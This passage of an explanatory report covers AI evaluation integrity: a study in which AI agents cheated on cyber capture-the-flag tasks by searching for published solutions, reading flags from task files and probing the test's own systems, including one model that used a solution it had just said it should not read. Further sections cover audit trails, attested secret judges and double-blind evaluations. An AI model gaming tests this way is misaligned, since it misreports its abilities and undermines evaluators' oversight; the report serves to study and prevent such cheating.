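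In the baseline condition, the prompt had no rule about cheating. The standard prompt included an instruction to solve the challenge legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the flag from the task's files. The severe prompt included a notice that the evaluation was monitored, a list of forbidden actions, and a warning of automatic failure even for a correct flag. Agents had web search in all three conditions. The harness checked the flag from outside the agent's environment, but such a check can't show how the agent obtained it.

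Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed all 1,518 transcripts, and a pattern-matching program searched for anything it had missed. Claude then reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled any that remained. The results exclude 23 runs because Grok 4.20 mostly stopped without acting under the standard prompt. Some percentages in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| | Baseline | Standard prompt | Severe prompt |
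|---|---|---|---|
| Runs analysed | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| Runs with a cheating attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| All passes | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Passes without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Number of passes with cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Runs with web cheating | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Runs that probed the test's own files or systems | 15 | 29 | 20 |

In the baseline condition, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, far more than the 3.4% that Stein and colleagues had found among successful Cybench runs. Part of the difference comes from Dreadnode's definition, which counted any search for a published solution as cheating, even one that found nothing. No rule forbade such searches in the baseline condition.

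Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap between the baseline pass rate and the clean pass rate to cheating. This probably overstates how much cheating inflated the score, because models solved many more challenges honestly when told to. If the clean pass rates under the two warnings are a better guide to ability, cheating added about 6 or 7 points to the baseline score. The table below shows clean passes, then passes with cheating, for six of the models.

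| Model | Baseline | Standard prompt | Severe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 + 11 | 20 + 0 | 14 + 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 + 4 | 17 + 0 | 16 + 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 + 6 | 10 + 1 | 10 + 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 + 8 | 9 + 2 | 7 + 1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 2 + 3 | Excluded | 1 + 3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 2 + 0 | 1 + 0 | 1 + 2 |

By the study's measure, cheating inflated GPT-5.4's baseline score from 2 to 10. But GPT-5.4 solved nine challenges cleanly under the standard prompt, so it evidently could have solved most of the ten without cheating. Cheating made a real difference on three of the hardest challenges. Models passed them 20 times at baseline, always with cheating, and no model solved any of them cleanly under the severe prompt.

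Eight models still had at least one pass that involved cheating under the severe prompt. Kouremetis (2026), in a blog post also titled *Every Model Cheats*, wrote that four models cheated more after a warning, but the paper finds that such increases could be due to chance. The largest increase was in Gemini 3 Flash, which attempted to cheat on 7 tasks at baseline and 16 under the standard prompt. Its sessions under the standard prompt were unusually long. It made no attempts to cheat under the severe prompt.

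Each model tried each task only once per condition, so the researchers advise against interpreting differences of four tasks or fewer for a single model. Opus 4.8's clean passes fell by more than that, from 20 to 14. The severe prompt may have discouraged some legitimate work, but with 22 models, one such drop could be chance.

Web cheating was 84% lower under the severe prompt than at baseline, but probing of the test's own files and systems rose slightly. Seven models that hadn't probed at baseline did so under the severe prompt. The prompt named several files that agents were not to read, which may have led some models to probe, though the study did not test this.

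In seven runs under the severe prompt, models broke a rule that they had just mentioned. In one, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a published solution after about 145 messages of honest work and wrote that it should not read the solution. About 80 messages later, it opened the page and used the answer.

Anti-cheating instructions are still worth including, since they take almost no effort to add and reduced passes with cheating by 86%. This is similar to the 87.7% reduction in exploits that Kouremetis and colleagues cite from the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which was achieved by securing the environment. But the effect of an instruction depends on the model. Cheating attempts by Opus 4.8 fell from 65% of tasks to none, while those by Grok 4.20 fell only from 52% to 43%. Blocking a website, by contrast, keeps both models from using it. Testers therefore can't treat an instruction as a trust boundary, and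 they have to check its effect on every new model.

### What to publish with a score

Readers need both the raw score and the cleaned score, along with the rule used to clean it. A reader who saw only one of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol would have been badly misled. Rerunning the affected tasks with the shortcut closed gives a fairer cleaned score than counting every affected run as a failure, if testers have the resources to do it.

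Developers rarely publish both. Kouremetis and colleagues checked documents from the four companies in their study that evaluate cyber abilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) and found that none reported auditing their cyber results for cheating. Anthropic excluded cheated runs from Claude Opus 4.7's software engineering scores but did not apply the same audit to its cyber scores.

Ganhotra argues that every published leaderboard should come with an audit trail. The trail would report how people checked the tasks, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what the developers did about leaks, and a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. People outside OpenAI cannot calculate such a score for SWE-Bench Pro, for example. In July 2026, OpenAI stopped recommending that benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified after finding that about 30% of the public tasks were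 broken, but it did not publish which ones.

The airline's audit trail should also include the exact version of the judge, the rubric, any stored corrections the judge received, the agent's instructions and the network settings. Published transcripts let outsiders look for problems that the airline missed. When people discovered that agents could read fixes in project histories, the public SWE-bench logs made it possible to check which results this had affected. A common format would make such records easier to compare, and the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* provides one for evaluation results.

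Official guidance is voluntary and still developing. NIST published a first draft of its practices for automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing and running benchmarks and reporting the results. In July, NAAIMES left the special problems of testing agents to other documents, including NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, deals more generally with assessing AI systems in real use. CAISI's account of its own changes is more specific about cheating than either announcement.

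### Openness and secrecy

Publishing everything would make an evaluation easy to check but also easy to exploit. If the airline releases all its requests and correct refunds, outsiders can spot a faulty request, but agents can find the answers. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative part of a benchmark and keeping the rest private. Even when testers can't share any transcripts, they can describe their settings and how they looked for cheating.

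Bicakci's proposal for grant review aims to keep the judge secret while still letting auditors check which judge ran. The model would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator can't read. The processor signs a record of the software, model and rubric it has loaded, a step called remote attestation. For each application, the system then produces a signed bundle:

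$$\mathcal{B} = \mathcal{E} \parallel \text{Sign}_{\text{TEE}}(\mathcal{E})$$

The record has two parts: the evidence, 𝓔, and the protected environment's signature on it. The evidence contains the judge's output, a timestamp and the attestation. It also contains hashes of the original application, the cleaned version, the full input to the judge and the output. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor compares the record with a public list of approved fingerprints. A swapped rubric or a mark altered afterwards would fail the check.

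The signature proves which judge ran, but not that its verdict was fair or correct. A biased rubric would pass the signature check every time. The agency could also approve a bad rubric, so Bicakci recommends that an independent body keep the list of approved rubrics. The protected environment adds cost and delay, which Bicakci does not measure.

Bicakci also expects secrecy to prevent applicants from systematically exploiting the judge. In peer review, however, abstracts tuned to one AI reviewer sometimes raised the ratings from another, so an applicant could practise on a public model without seeing the agency's.

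Similar hardware can keep a test secret from the company whose model is being tested. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that previously either an outside evaluator had to show its questions to the developer or the developer had to hand over its model. In Google DeepMind's August 2026 pilot, the evaluators couldn't see the model's parameters and Google couldn't see the questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the unreleased questions came from MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined on such methods.

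The pilot ran on Google's own cloud, so an outsider still has to trust the hardware and its attestation. A developer who can't see the questions also can't point out faulty ones, which matters because OpenAI found many broken tasks in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* takes a simpler approach, in which a government body holds the test data and publishes the results. Developers volunteer their models for testing, initially on tasks involving quantum dots, genomics and video. NIST warns that the results may not carry over to other data and tasks.

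Secrecy can also limit what an evaluator may say. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve METR's report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.
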